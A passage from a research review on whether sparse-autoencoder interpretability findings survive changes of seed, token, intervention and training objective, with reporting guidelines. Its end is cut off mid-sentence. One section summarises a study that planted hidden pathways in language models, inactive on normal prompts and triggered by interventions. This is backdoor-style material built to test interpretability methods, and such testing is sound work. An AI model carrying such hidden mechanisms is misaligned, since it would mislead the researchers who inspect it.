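where v_a is the variance between latents, v_ab the latent-by-dictionary variance, and v_e the remaining variance. With invented variances of 40, 10 and 50 and n = 5, Eρ² is 40 / (40 + 10 + 10), or about 0.67. Removing v_ab raises it to 40 / 50 = 0.80. The higher coefficients in the table follow from the smaller v_ab, so they aren't separate evidence.

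Noël describes n as the number of dictionaries, but averaging over dictionaries would shrink v_ab as well. The formula makes more sense for a single dictionary measured at n tokens per latent. The experiment had six dictionaries and six tokens, so n is six and the results are the same either way.

With n = 1, as in the common practice of measuring at one token, the invented example gives only 0.40. This matters because v_e is large in practice. In a smaller run on Gemma-2-2B, differences between the tokens of one latent in one dictionary made up 67.4% of all variance. Noël couldn't explain these differences, since the token's place in the text and the latent's activity there accounted for only about 0.5% of them.

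### How far the result extends

The fall in variance depends partly on how the shared tokens are chosen. Tokens where a latent is clearly active in all six dictionaries may also be those where the dictionaries agree most, so Noël tried a second rule that doesn't favour them. The latent-by-dictionary share stayed at 0.0% in Gemma-2-2B but was 6.3% in Gemma-3-1B, where about half of the improvement remained.

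The comparison also covers only latents that were active at common tokens in all six dictionaries, which were 55% of those sampled in Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Gemma-3-1B. The excluded latents peaked on less consistent tokens, and Noël concludes that the problem is larger for them. This is likely, but nobody knows whether shared tokens would solve the problem for them, because they had no suitable shared tokens to test.

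Also, latent i may not have been the same latent in all six dictionaries. In the ordinary one, the median cosine similarity between a latent's starting and final directions was only 0.23. Latents that moved this far could have ended up with different meanings, and that alone would lower agreement about the top token.

A check on public dictionaries avoids both this difficulty and the small training budget. Noël took six Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma-2-2B and matched their latents by direction. Matched latents had the same top token in 30% to 48% of cases, depending on the pair of dictionaries. For one pair, even latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9 had the same top token only 60% of the time. So the basic problem also exists in well-trained dictionaries, though it is milder there than one would infer from the 13.9% figure.

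This check doesn't show that shared tokens fix the problem at full scale. Noël writes that testing this requires dictionaries with the same starting weights, and that no public collection has them. But Paulo and Belrose learned that the Gemma Scope SAEs all started from one seed, so those of equal width might allow this test. Both models tested so far are Gemma models.

The amount of evaluation text deserves particular caution, because explanations that held on 96 sequences failed on 384, even though they had been statistically significant and had held in subsets of the data. Noël withdrew five claims during the project and rejected two further explanations. An early version of the paper used each dictionary's own tokens and concluded that causal importance is not a property of the latent, a claim Noël withdrew after measuring at shared tokens.

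### The size of the edit and the first token

Removing a strongly active latent changes the activation more than removing a weakly active one. In Noël's data, the median length of this change was 3.6 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.8 for the most frequent tenth. Dividing the KL divergence by this length can reverse a result. Noël compared the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary's latents with equally rare latents from an untrained dictionary. The trained latents had 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones by raw KL divergence, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of length. Both differences were statistically significant.

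The raw effect shows what removing the latent does, and the effect per unit of edit length shows how sensitive the model is to the latent's direction. Dividing by length doesn't fully correct for the size of the edit, because the KL divergence of a small edit grows roughly with the square of its length. It is best to report both effects, along with the length.

The first position in a text should be treated separately because it usually holds a special start-of-text token, whose activation can be huge. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction was 0.44 at this position and about 0.93 elsewhere. Including the first position lowered the explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5, which would make a good dictionary look useless. Noël recommends leaving out special tokens before averaging.

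### Removing a latent's counterpart from another seed

Noël's six dictionaries shared a seed, so they can't show whether an ablation gives the same result after retraining with a new one. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He removed a latent from every part of the image, which avoids the choice of a single token. Separately, he removed its closest match from a dictionary trained with another seed, and compared the changes δ and δ′ in the model's output:

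ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

with both sums over the test images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, meaning that the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first.

The share of pairs that passed was 12% for layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% for layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% for layer 11 of DINOv2 with half as many latents. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a dictionary with random directions.

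Matching by direction was not enough. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had cosine similarities above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder, and 208 of them failed. The difference between what two latents add to the activations explains why. Relative to the first latent's contribution, it is

1 + r² − 2·r·c·q

where c is the cosine similarity of their directions, q the cosine similarity of their values across tokens, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. If r is 1 and both similarities are 0.9, the result is 0.38, which is above the limit of 0.25. With similarities of 0.95, it is about 0.20. This formula correctly predicted the outcome for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, and it doesn't require running the later layers. Nobody has shown that it works as well for language models, but it would be a cheap first check on counterparts of latent 4,217.

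### Large effects that come from the dictionary

Researchers often rank latents by the size of their ablation effects and study the top few. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in many models these latents were less reproducible across runs than latents in general. In GPT-2, only 5.5% of the 50 latents with the largest effects had a match in another run, compared with 47% of all latents.

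They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain tokens. Because of them, a single direction v can account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. A dictionary can represent a component of length L along v with one latent that points along v. It can also use two latents that are mostly perpendicular to v and point in opposite directions, so that their perpendicular parts cancel. If each has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with v, each needs a value of 5L. Switching off one of them has a large effect because it breaks the cancellation and moves the activation by 5L, mostly perpendicular to v.

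Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the sideways part of each top latent's contribution. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the total effect. The sideways directions can differ between runs, so such latents rarely recur.

The replacement value changes which latents rank highest. The table shows the share of the top 50 latents that had a match in another run. The resampling tests covered only selected latents for all models except GPT-2.

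| Model | All latents | Zero | Mean | Resampled at every token | Resampled only where active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47% | 5.5% | 4% | 4% | 83% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 6% | 2% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 39.5% | 39.5% | 8% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 6% | 6% | 0% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 87% | 86.5% | 73% | 90% |

The claim that the most important latents don't recur is therefore conditional. It holds for zero and mean ablation in several models, but not in Gemma-2-2B, where v accounts for less of the variance. It also depends on the type of SAE, since 95% to 100% of the top 50 latents recurred in standard SAEs, whose penalty discourages such cancelling pairs.

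Delisle and Tan's simple remedy for an existing dictionary was to leave out latents whose squared cosine similarity with v was 0.01 or more. This removed at most 4% of latents. Of the 50 highest-ranked latents that remained, 77.5% to 96% recurred. If latent 4,217 has a surprisingly large effect, its similarity with v is worth checking first.

Small effects can mislead too. If the dictionary contains a near-copy of latent 4,217, removing that latent leaves the copy in place. Later layers can also partly compensate for the loss, which *The Hydra Effect* calls self-repair.

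### Choosing latents by correlation

Since ablating every latent is slow, researchers often select candidates by scoring how strongly each latent's activity correlates with a behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examined whether these scores predict the effects of interventions. They used public dictionaries for GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma models on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's language.

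In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent ranked first by a statistical importance score barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers picked this example afterwards for its contrast, but their overall results are consistent with it.

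For each latent, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the answer's log-probability from the last token's activation along the latent's direction. This gives a predicted change ρ for any edit. They compared it with

α = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F

where Δ is the edit and ∇F is the gradient, which gives the model's sensitivity to small changes in each activation. For a fixed edit along the latent's direction, α was typically only 3% to 5% of the size that the regression predicted. For ablations, the gradient gave the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. The regression's figures look worse than guessing partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong.

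Many of those zeros arise because the regression uses only the last token. In the Turkish example, a latent could be active on "Turkey" but inactive on "speak", the last token. The regression would then predict that removing the latent changes nothing, though removing it at "Turkey" might matter a lot. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the regression predicted almost no effect for 29% to 37% of selected latents even though the gradient showed a clear effect. Nearly all of these latents were never active at the last token. In Llama, the share was 4%.

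Guo and colleagues prove that the whole gap splits into three terms,

ρ − α = s + c − e

The term s is nonzero if the output depends nonlinearly on the activations. The term c covers differences between what the edit changes and what normally varies with the regression's input, including activity at other tokens. For instance, if two numbers in the activation are always equal but the output depends only on the second, a regression on the first predicts a strong effect, but changing the first alone does nothing. The term e appears when the size of the edit correlates with the model's sensitivity across prompts.

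Collecting more scores of the same kind doesn't solve this, because an edit can move activations in a direction that never varied in the data. Researchers can instead compute the gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt. But the gradient describes small edits, and its prediction failed for most latents when the researchers added a latent's direction at five times its highest observed activity. For every model and task, removing sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than removing sets chosen by correlation. A large effect still doesn't show that a latent's label is correct.

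### Right answers by an unusual route

An intervention can also produce the expected change through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden pathways into four language models. The pathways were inactive on all normal test prompts but could switch on when an intervention pushed the activations into an unusual state. The researchers could turn a pathway off to test whether an intervention's effect depended on it.

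They tested interventions meant to change the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". Methods that train a direction until the intervention works were especially prone to the problem. On the pronoun task, when a planted pathway's activity was visible in single units, 81% to 100% of these methods' successes came mainly through that pathway. The distance between an edited activation and the nearest normal one didn't reveal these cases. If anything, edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations.

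In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did so on one difficult grammar task, in which the trained direction had to avoid the model's main signal. Liu and Chen didn't test zero ablation of single latents. The risk is probably lower there, since nobody trains the edit to produce a particular answer. One could check latent 4,217 by replacing its value on legal passages with values it takes on other legal passages and on ordinary web text. Both replacements keep the latent within its normal range. If the latent drives legal wording, the web-text values should reduce the share of legal terms more.

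## Which ablation studies does each kind of claim need?

An ablation study is useful only if it varies something that could show the claim to be false. One dictionary may be enough to test a claim about the effect of one latent, but a claim that the model itself contains that latent needs to be tested with several dictionaries.

### Two ways a claim can outrun its evidence

Joshi and colleagues start from the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the researcher's question, and compare it with what the experiment measured. For the claim that latent 4,217 "drives legal wording", the estimand is how much legal wording changes when the latent changes. A description score only measures how well a label predicts the latent's activity.

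A rung mismatch means using the wrong kind of evidence for a claim, such as a correlation to support a causal claim. Evidence of the right kind can still fit several explanations, which is called an identification gap. Suppose switching off a few attention heads changes a behaviour, and a paper calls these heads "the circuit". The experiment shows that the heads matter on the tested prompts, but another set of heads might matter just as much.

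A rung mismatch, such as a causal claim based on a probe's accuracy, needs a different experiment, because repeating the probe with new seeds and corpora still wouldn't measure a causal effect. An ablation study can narrow an identification gap, because each changed choice may rule out an alternative explanation. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a steering vector that reliably makes a model more polite. A paper may report that the model uses this vector to represent politeness, although the vector may mix several concepts. Labeling a latent "honesty" leaves a similar gap if the honest examples were also more formal than the dishonest ones.

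They also examined how often the wording of papers allows a stronger reading than the method supports. A language model, with some human checking, classified 186 claims from 50 papers by the rung of the method and the rung of the wording. The wording was potentially too strong in 53.5% of the claims. In 12%, the gap was two rungs, as when the only evidence that a model "encodes" something is a probe result.

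The exact share means little, because seven language models repeated the classification with fixed instructions and their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. Under those instructions, "encodes" counts as a claim on the highest rung, but in the paper's own checklist for authors, "X encodes Y" counts as an association. Joshi and colleagues stress that the gaps aren't evidence that the findings are wrong, but the gaps do suggest that a verb like "encodes" isn't enough for readers to tell what the researchers measured.

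### What to vary for each claim

| Claim | Vary | Hold fixed | Control | Result that defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information is readable | Source of the examples, type of probe | Model, layer, concept | Control labels; a random-weight model, if the claim is about learning | A probe fitted on all sources together does no better than the control |
| A latent matches a description | Evaluation corpus, range of activation strengths | Model, dictionary, description | The same description scored against other latents | The description doesn't predict the latent's activity on a new corpus |
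| A latent has a causal effect | Prompts, token, replacement value | Model, dictionary, latent, measure of change | Edits of the same length along other directions | The effect is no larger than the control's, or vanishes under another reasonable replacement value |
| A latent is the model's own unit, or the only mechanism | Seed, width, sparsity, training objective, training text | Model, layer, corpus, matching rule | Random dictionary; dictionary for a random-weight model | Most retrained dictionaries have no counterpart, or other latents explain the behaviour equally well |
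| One dictionary is better than another | Training seeds of both, evaluation seed | Model, layer, training text, sparsity, test | Untrained dictionary; a simple method without a dictionary | Runs of one method differ as much as the two methods do |

A single failed probe rarely defeats a claim that information is readable, as the truth probes that failed on lies showed. The type of probe is also part of the claim. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two independent features stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 on a share p of inputs and 0 otherwise. No linear probe can explain more than half of the variance of f₁. A probe that sets negative values of h to zero explains

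1 − p / (1 − p)

which is about 95% when p is 0.05. A failed linear probe would therefore defeat the claim "linearly readable", but not "readable".

To test a description, the most useful new texts are near misses, such as formal non-legal text and informal legal text. If the claim is that dictionaries for this model have a latent for legal language, the researcher also has to vary the dictionary. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) does this with four separately trained dictionaries, looking for latents with the same role instead of the same index. A latent for the main role passed every control in three of the four dictionaries. For an auxiliary role, only the reference dictionary had a latent that passed, and one dictionary had no candidate. Testing the reference dictionary alone would not have revealed this difference between the roles.

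A causal claim may be about whether a latent can produce a behaviour or about whether the model depends on the latent for it. If adding latent 4,217 to a recipe produces legal wording, the latent is sufficient under those conditions. If removing it from a contract reduces legal wording, the model was relying on it there. Testing both is sensible, though it doesn't exclude other routes to the same behaviour. A researcher can also rerun the same contract without the latent, but Joshi and colleagues argue that a claim about what would have happened also needs a model of what stays fixed. For instance, later layers may compensate for the missing latent.

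Claims that a latent is the model's own unit need the most retraining, and showing that the SAE has a stable effect is no substitute. *Sparse Autoencoders as Implicit Diversification Regularisers for Cross-Sectional Cryptocurrency Returns* (2026) reports an SAE's effect on an investment portfolio in all 25 combinations of period and seed. But among 3,200 matched pairs of latents from different seeds, the most similar pair had a cosine similarity of only 0.23. A claim that one of these latents is a real market factor therefore doesn't survive a new seed, even though the portfolio effect does. Even a latent that appears with every seed may not be the model's own unit, because all the runs share a training objective that could have produced it.

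### When the training objective creates the finding

This happened with crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models at once. Each latent has a single value for an input but two directions, one per model. Researchers at Anthropic used crosscoders to study what fine-tuning adds to a model. If a latent's direction for the base model is close to zero in length, the concept seems to exist only in the fine-tuned chat model. A latent is usually counted as "chat-only" when its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

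Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two flaws in this inference. For a latent with value f, the standard crosscoder adds a penalty proportional to

f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where the d's are its two directions. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 0.5 to the base model's activations and the penalty has weight 1. Leaving the contribution out adds 0.25 to the squared error, while including it adds 0.5 to the penalty. Training therefore shrinks the base direction to zero although the base model has the concept. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

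In latent decoupling, training splits a shared concept between two latents. One shared latent with activation f and two directions of length 1 adds 2f to the sparsity penalty. Two separate latents, one for each model, add f each, so the loss is the same either way. A BatchTopK crosscoder should reduce both problems. It doesn't penalise length, and it limits the number of active latents, so two separate latents would take up two places instead of one.

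Minder and colleagues trained both types on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. To check the chat-only latents, they scaled each latent's contribution to the chat model to best fit the base model's activations, then divided that scaling factor by the one that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage.

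Most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this check, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed. The researchers then took equal numbers of latents from both crosscoders, ranked them by the lengths of their directions, and split each ranking into a more chat-specific half and a less chat-specific half. They added each half to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the ordinary chat model's. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more chat-specific half reduced the difference in predictions over the first nine tokens by 50%, and the other half by 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the more chat-specific half did no better than the other.

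With all latents added, both crosscoders reduced the difference by 78%. They had captured about the same amount of the difference between the two models but divided it differently among their latents. Changing the training objective would therefore have invalidated most claims about particular chat-only latents, but not a claim about the total.

Retraining with a new seed would probably have missed the problem, since similar artefacts appeared in another group's standard crosscoders. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses BatchTopK because of these artefacts. The experiments covered only middle layers of small models. A crosscoder also can't show whether a chat-specific latent is a new concept or an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

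### Why changing one choice at a time can mislead

Suppose a researcher claims that a model's dictionaries contain a latent that detects legal text. For each dictionary, they select the latent closest to a legal-text probe and measure its F1 on a corpus. The claim passes if F1 is at least 0.60. They have three dictionaries, two probe sets and two corpora, which makes 12 combinations. All the numbers in this example are invented.

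Probe set 1 compares legal text with other formal writing, and probe set 2 compares contracts with recipes. Nearly all the formal text in corpus A is legal, while corpus B also contains academic papers and official letters.

| Dictionary | Set 1, corpus A | Set 1, corpus B | Set 2, corpus A | Set 2, corpus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
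| 3 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

The usual ablation study starts from one combination, here dictionary 1 with probe set 1 and corpus A, and changes one choice at a time. Dictionary 2 gives 0.70, dictionary 3 gives 0.72, probe set 2 gives 0.72 and corpus B gives 0.71. All four values pass, so the paper reports that the result is robust to the dictionary, the probe set and the corpus.

But the claim fails in all three cells that combine probe set 2 with corpus B. With probe set 2, the researcher picks a latent for formal language. In corpus A, formal text is almost always legal, so the mistake does no harm. In corpus B, the latent is also active on academic papers. If the effects of the two changes simply added up, F1 for dictionary 1 would fall by 0.02 and 0.03, to 0.69, but the measured value is 0.31. Only a crossed design, which measures every combination, is certain to find this interaction.

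The 12 cells support a conditional claim. In these three dictionaries, the latent chosen with probe set 1 detects legal text in both corpora, while the latent chosen with probe set 2 does so only in corpus A. Reporting that the claim held in 75% of cases would be misleading, because that share depends on which conditions the researcher included. Reporting the average would be worse, because the mean F1 over all 12 cells is 0.61, which passes despite the failures with probe set 2 in corpus B.

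The table also supports only a limited claim about other dictionaries, because three are too few to show how often such a latent is missing.

Testing every combination of these choices takes little extra work, because the one-at-a-time study already needs all three dictionaries and both probe sets. The other seven cells require only more evaluation. When there are too many choices to cross fully, the researcher can cross just those that seem likely to interact, such as the probe set and the corpus. Testing at least one cell in which every choice differs from the starting point also helps. Here, dictionary 2 with probe set 2 and corpus B would have revealed the failure.

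*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes a study of this kind. The model, AION-1, estimates properties of galaxies from images and other data, including a mask that marks where software detected the galaxy. A misplaced mask badly disrupts the estimates, and the researchers tested whether steering with mask-sensitive latents could repair them. They trained 15 dictionaries, covering every combination of three widths and three sparsity levels, with two extra seeds for each width at the middle sparsity level.

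All 15 dictionaries recovered more of the lost performance (26.0% to 74.7%) than a random direction of the same length (13.4%). Only two did better than the difference between average activations with correct and misplaced masks, which recovered 64.3%. Three dictionaries with the same width and sparsity but different seeds recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. A paper that tested only one dictionary could therefore have reported either that SAEs beat the simple difference in averages or that they lose to it.

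The best result is hard to interpret because not every seed was run at every sparsity level. It came from a configuration run with only one seed, and it beat principal component analysis at the same sparsity by 6.6 percentage points. That margin is much smaller than the 18.4-point difference between seeds elsewhere.

Averaging results over seeds treats differences between seeds as noise. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers often make this choice without saying so. Averaging is the right choice for a claim about a training method. But a company that plans to monitor a model with one particular public dictionary also needs to know that dictionary's peculiarities.

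### Why the rules should come before the run

The number of failures in the 12-cell table depends on the pass mark. One cell fails at 0.30, three at 0.60 and six at 0.70. A researcher who picks the pass mark after seeing the scores can make the claim look almost universal or fragile.

Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, measured how much a threshold can matter by training small dictionaries with three seeds on artificial data with known features. A feature counted as recovered if some latent was similar enough to it. At the standard threshold, 55% of the features were recovered with some seeds but not with others, though the average similarity between a feature and its closest latent changed by at most 0.0054. Individual similarity scores must have crossed the threshold by small amounts or changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. It is therefore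 best to fix the threshold in advance and report the scores too, so that readers can see which results were close to the threshold.

Choosing other settings after seeing the results can also make the results look better than they are. In the astronomy study, the researchers fixed the steering strength beforehand. At higher strengths, even random directions recovered up to 48%, so picking the best strength for each dictionary afterwards would have overstated the results.

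*PhysSAE* wrote the predictions, thresholds and scoring rules for its main claims into its analysis code and stored a timestamped record with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. It did this before training the networks for the final test on equations it hadn't used during development. The code scored the results automatically.

For latent 4,217, the plan should state how the researcher will select the latent, which combinations they will test, what counts as a counterpart in another dictionary, and which result would make them withdraw or narrow the claim. Since writing this plan requires exploring a dictionary first, the researcher can explore freely on one part of the data, write the plan, and run the test on the rest.

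### Checks in order of cost

Many checks don't require training anything, and it makes sense to start with those that could defeat the claim most cheaply:

1. **Score the existing result again.** Use new evaluation seeds, another corpus and near misses.
2. **Run the controls that need no new dictionary training.** These include an untrained dictionary and a dictionary with shuffled directions. Control labels only require refitting a small probe.
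3. **Vary the intervention.** New prompts, tokens and replacement values only require running the model again.
4. **Try released dictionaries.** Public collections often include several widths and sparsity levels for the same layer. Those that started from the same seed can't show what a new seed would do.
5. **Refit the probes.** Once the activations are stored, fitting a linear probe to new examples is quick, but labelling the examples may not be.
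6. **Retrain the dictionary.** Start with new seeds, then change the training text and the objective.
7. **Go beyond the original model.** Train dictionaries on a random-weight copy, or repeat the study on another model.

If a check that needs little compute fails, the researcher can narrow the claim before running one that needs more. For example, a latent that is active on every official letter isn't a latent for legal language, so there is no point in training five dictionaries to test whether a legal-language latent recurs. Even if the quicker checks pass, a claim that a latent is the model's own unit still requires retraining the dictionary, and two extra seeds are too few to show how reliably the latent recurs.

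Training the extra dictionaries on much less text is a poor way to save money. Ghosh and colleagues found that such dictionaries can preserve the model's predictions while sharing few latents with a fully trained one. If a latent had no counterpart in one of them, it would be hard to tell whether the shorter training was the reason.

### Repeating the Claude results on Llama

A replication from January 2026 shows how much researchers can learn without training a dictionary. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt used open tools to try to reproduce the main findings of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study of Claude 3 Sonnet. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of 32 SAEs, one per layer, each with 32,768 latents that a language model had already described.

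The basic results held up. A latent at layer 18, described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Its activity rose steadily across four groups of sentences, from unrelated to clearly about coffee. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but amplifying the latent made the model write about coffee instead. Suppressing the latent removed coffee from a sentence about a Brazilian crop that Swedes have at breakfast.

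The descriptions were less reliable. A latent at layer 29 described as "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket". Another latent's description mentioned climate change, but the latent was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Layer 18 had five latents with descriptions related to coffee. The researchers chose ten words or phrases to fit each description and compared the activity of all five latents on each group. The intended latent was the most active in only two of the five groups.

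Context also affected whether a latent was active. A latent for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

The effect of steering depended on the layer and the strength. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering in late layers had little effect. Amplifying a tennis latent with a strength of 1 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and a strength of 2 changed it to tennis. A latent about coffee and health produced coffee at a strength of 5 and tea at 6. The grammar began to break down at 8.

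These examples show that an automatic description can't be relied on to say what a latent responds to or what it will do when amplified. They don't show how often descriptions fail, because the researchers chose the latents by hand. The researchers also sampled the model's text with one fixed seed, so the change from baseball to soccer when the latent was steered could be a random side effect of slightly different probabilities. Drawing several samples at each steering strength, and also steering with random directions of the same length, would test this.

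The study also can't show which change made the results more fragile than the original paper suggests, because Ronge and colleagues used a different model, different dictionaries and a different system for writing descriptions. The steering strengths aren't directly comparable, since *Scaling Monosemanticity* expressed them as multiples of a latent's maximum activity. The wrong description of the "coff" latent could come from the labelling system alone. Writing new descriptions for the same latents with a second system would test this without any training.

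## How should a paper state what its result depends on?

An ablation study helps readers only if the paper reports what the researchers varied and what they held fixed. To check how well current papers do this, Noël read five, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which researchers switch off single latents and measure the size of the effect. The token at which researchers measure the effect can make two dictionaries seem to give different results for a latent, but none of the five papers reports that token as part of the result. *Scaling Monosemanticity* comes closest, with case studies that each use one hand-picked token. Four of the five papers also don't state whether the researchers adjusted the effect for the size of the edit.

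This audit covers what the papers report, which may differ from what the researchers did. Noël expects that several applied such controls without reporting them. An early draft of the audit paper itself left out that each latent was measured at its most active token, because this "did not look like a choice". An omission is therefore not evidence that a result is wrong, but readers can't check or repeat a control they don't know about.

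*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) checks ten papers for the assumptions behind their causal claims, such as the assumption that an SAE finds the model's own units rather than an arbitrary set of directions. None of the papers had a section for these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but this is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

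General instructions to authors don't seem to be enough. The author checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, already requires claims to reflect how far the results should generalise. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) gives only "Yes, accurate." as the justification for its answer. A question this broad doesn't prompt authors to name a seed or a token that their result depends on.

### Four proposals

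Noël asks authors who ablate latents to report four things:

- the position of the measurement, and how many positions they measured per latent
- the effect per unit of edit length
- pooled statistics without special tokens, after checking that the explained variance is as high as expected
- the range of results across reasonable ways of training the dictionary

Other items on the list, such as near-copies of a latent and how the researchers sampled latents, matter less because they change the size of an effect but not its sign. The list is specific enough to follow, but it covers only ablations, not probes or their labels.

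Song and colleagues want papers to report how well dictionaries from different seeds agree, using a score such as PW-MCC, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Authors who don't compute it should list that as a limitation. They acknowledge that their score holds the training text and the model fixed, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing either. The score is also an average, so it can't support a claim about a single latent.

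The broadest record comes from a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They describe each study s as

T(s) = (D_s, O_s, F_s; Z_s)

where D is the design of the dictionary, O is what the researchers did with the latents (describe, predict, trace or edit), and F is the language task. These three facets show which studies are comparable. Z holds qualifiers that may explain why comparable studies disagree, including the model version, the place in the network, the data, the selection of latents and the intervention.

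The facets matter because studies with similar labels can have opposite goals. Of two studies in the survey that work with "language features", one removes information about language from text embeddings so that a search can find documents in any language, and the other strengthens that information to make a chatbot answer in a chosen language. The record is designed for sorting published studies, so it has no field for the range of results, and its named qualifiers don't include the seed.

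*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states as its "Principle 0" that every inference about a mechanism depends on how researchers measured it, so they should always ask how much of their interpretation comes from the measurement. This applies to circuits, probes and populations of neurons as well as latents. A later principle usefully recommends looking for the level of description that stays the same when conditions change. For example, a subspace may stay the same across seeds while its individual latents vary. But the principles don't list what to report, so a paper could follow them and still omit the seed.

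All four proposals treat the measurement as part of the finding. Noël asks for results from more than one dictionary, as do Song and colleagues, and for details of the intervention, as do Lamsiyah and colleagues. None of them has an item for failed checks, but *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) does, asking researchers to report negative cases.

### A reporting list

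Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They favour minimal guidelines, like the standard in biology that sets out what a report on a gene-expression experiment must contain. The list below combines the proposals into a similarly minimal guideline, which only requires authors to state facts about their study. The entries for latent 4,217 are invented.

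| Report | Entry for latent 4,217 |
|---|---|
| Model and layer | Model M, version 1.2, residual stream at layer 12 |
| Dictionary | D1: Top-k, 16,384 latents, 64 active per token, seed 0, 500 million tokens of web text, directions of length 1 |
| Probe | Logistic regression on 2,000 formal passages; two lawyers labelled each as legal or not |
| Evaluation corpus | 3,000 contracts, court opinions and academic papers, without start-of-text tokens |
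| Selection of the latent | Best of 16,384 at telling contracts from recipes |
| Intervention | Value set to zero at every token of 200 openings of business letters |
| Effect | Legal terms fall from 9% to 4% of words; median edit length 6 |
| Range across alternatives | Five new seeds: three counterparts, with falls of 3 to 5 points; two dictionaries without one |
| Failed checks | Active on 60% of contracts but also on 52% of academic papers |
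| Code and weights | Weights of all six dictionaries, prompts, code and the score of every run |

The entry on selection helps explain the failed check, because a search that compares contracts with recipes may find a latent for formal English. A reader told only that the latent was "identified automatically" would miss this.

The length of a dictionary's directions affects what an intervention does. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that doubling the length of a direction and halving its latent's value leaves the reconstruction unchanged. But "added 5 to the latent" describes an edit of length 5 if the direction has length 1, and an edit of length 10 if it has length 2. Authors can avoid this ambiguity by also reporting the size of the edit as a distance in activation space.

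A paper that reports a range of results across alternatives should name each alternative and give its result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares more than 7,500 defensible ways to analyse which parts of a model produce its behaviour on one task. The most common conclusion, in 41% of the analyses, was a widely distributed circuit in the early layers. The next, in 28%, was a sparse circuit in the late layers. Two analyses picked at random disagreed 73% of the time, and they still disagreed 39.5% of the time when the claim had only two possible values. A paper that ran just one of these analyses would have had a clear finding to report and no sign of this disagreement. The percentages depend on which analyses count as defensible, so a paper that reports them should still list the alternatives.

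Noël's paper is a good example of how to report failures. An appendix reprints the analysis behind a withdrawn claim and labels it as superseded. The paper also describes a bug that caused a comparison between two corpora to use samples with only 7 of 240 latents in common, so a difference between latents looked like an effect of the corpus. The released code now blocks comparisons between samples that share fewer than 80% of their latents.

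### Three sentences, rewritten

The first example is about a readable concept. The overbroad version is "Model M understands legal language by layer 12." With invented numbers, a conditional version would be:

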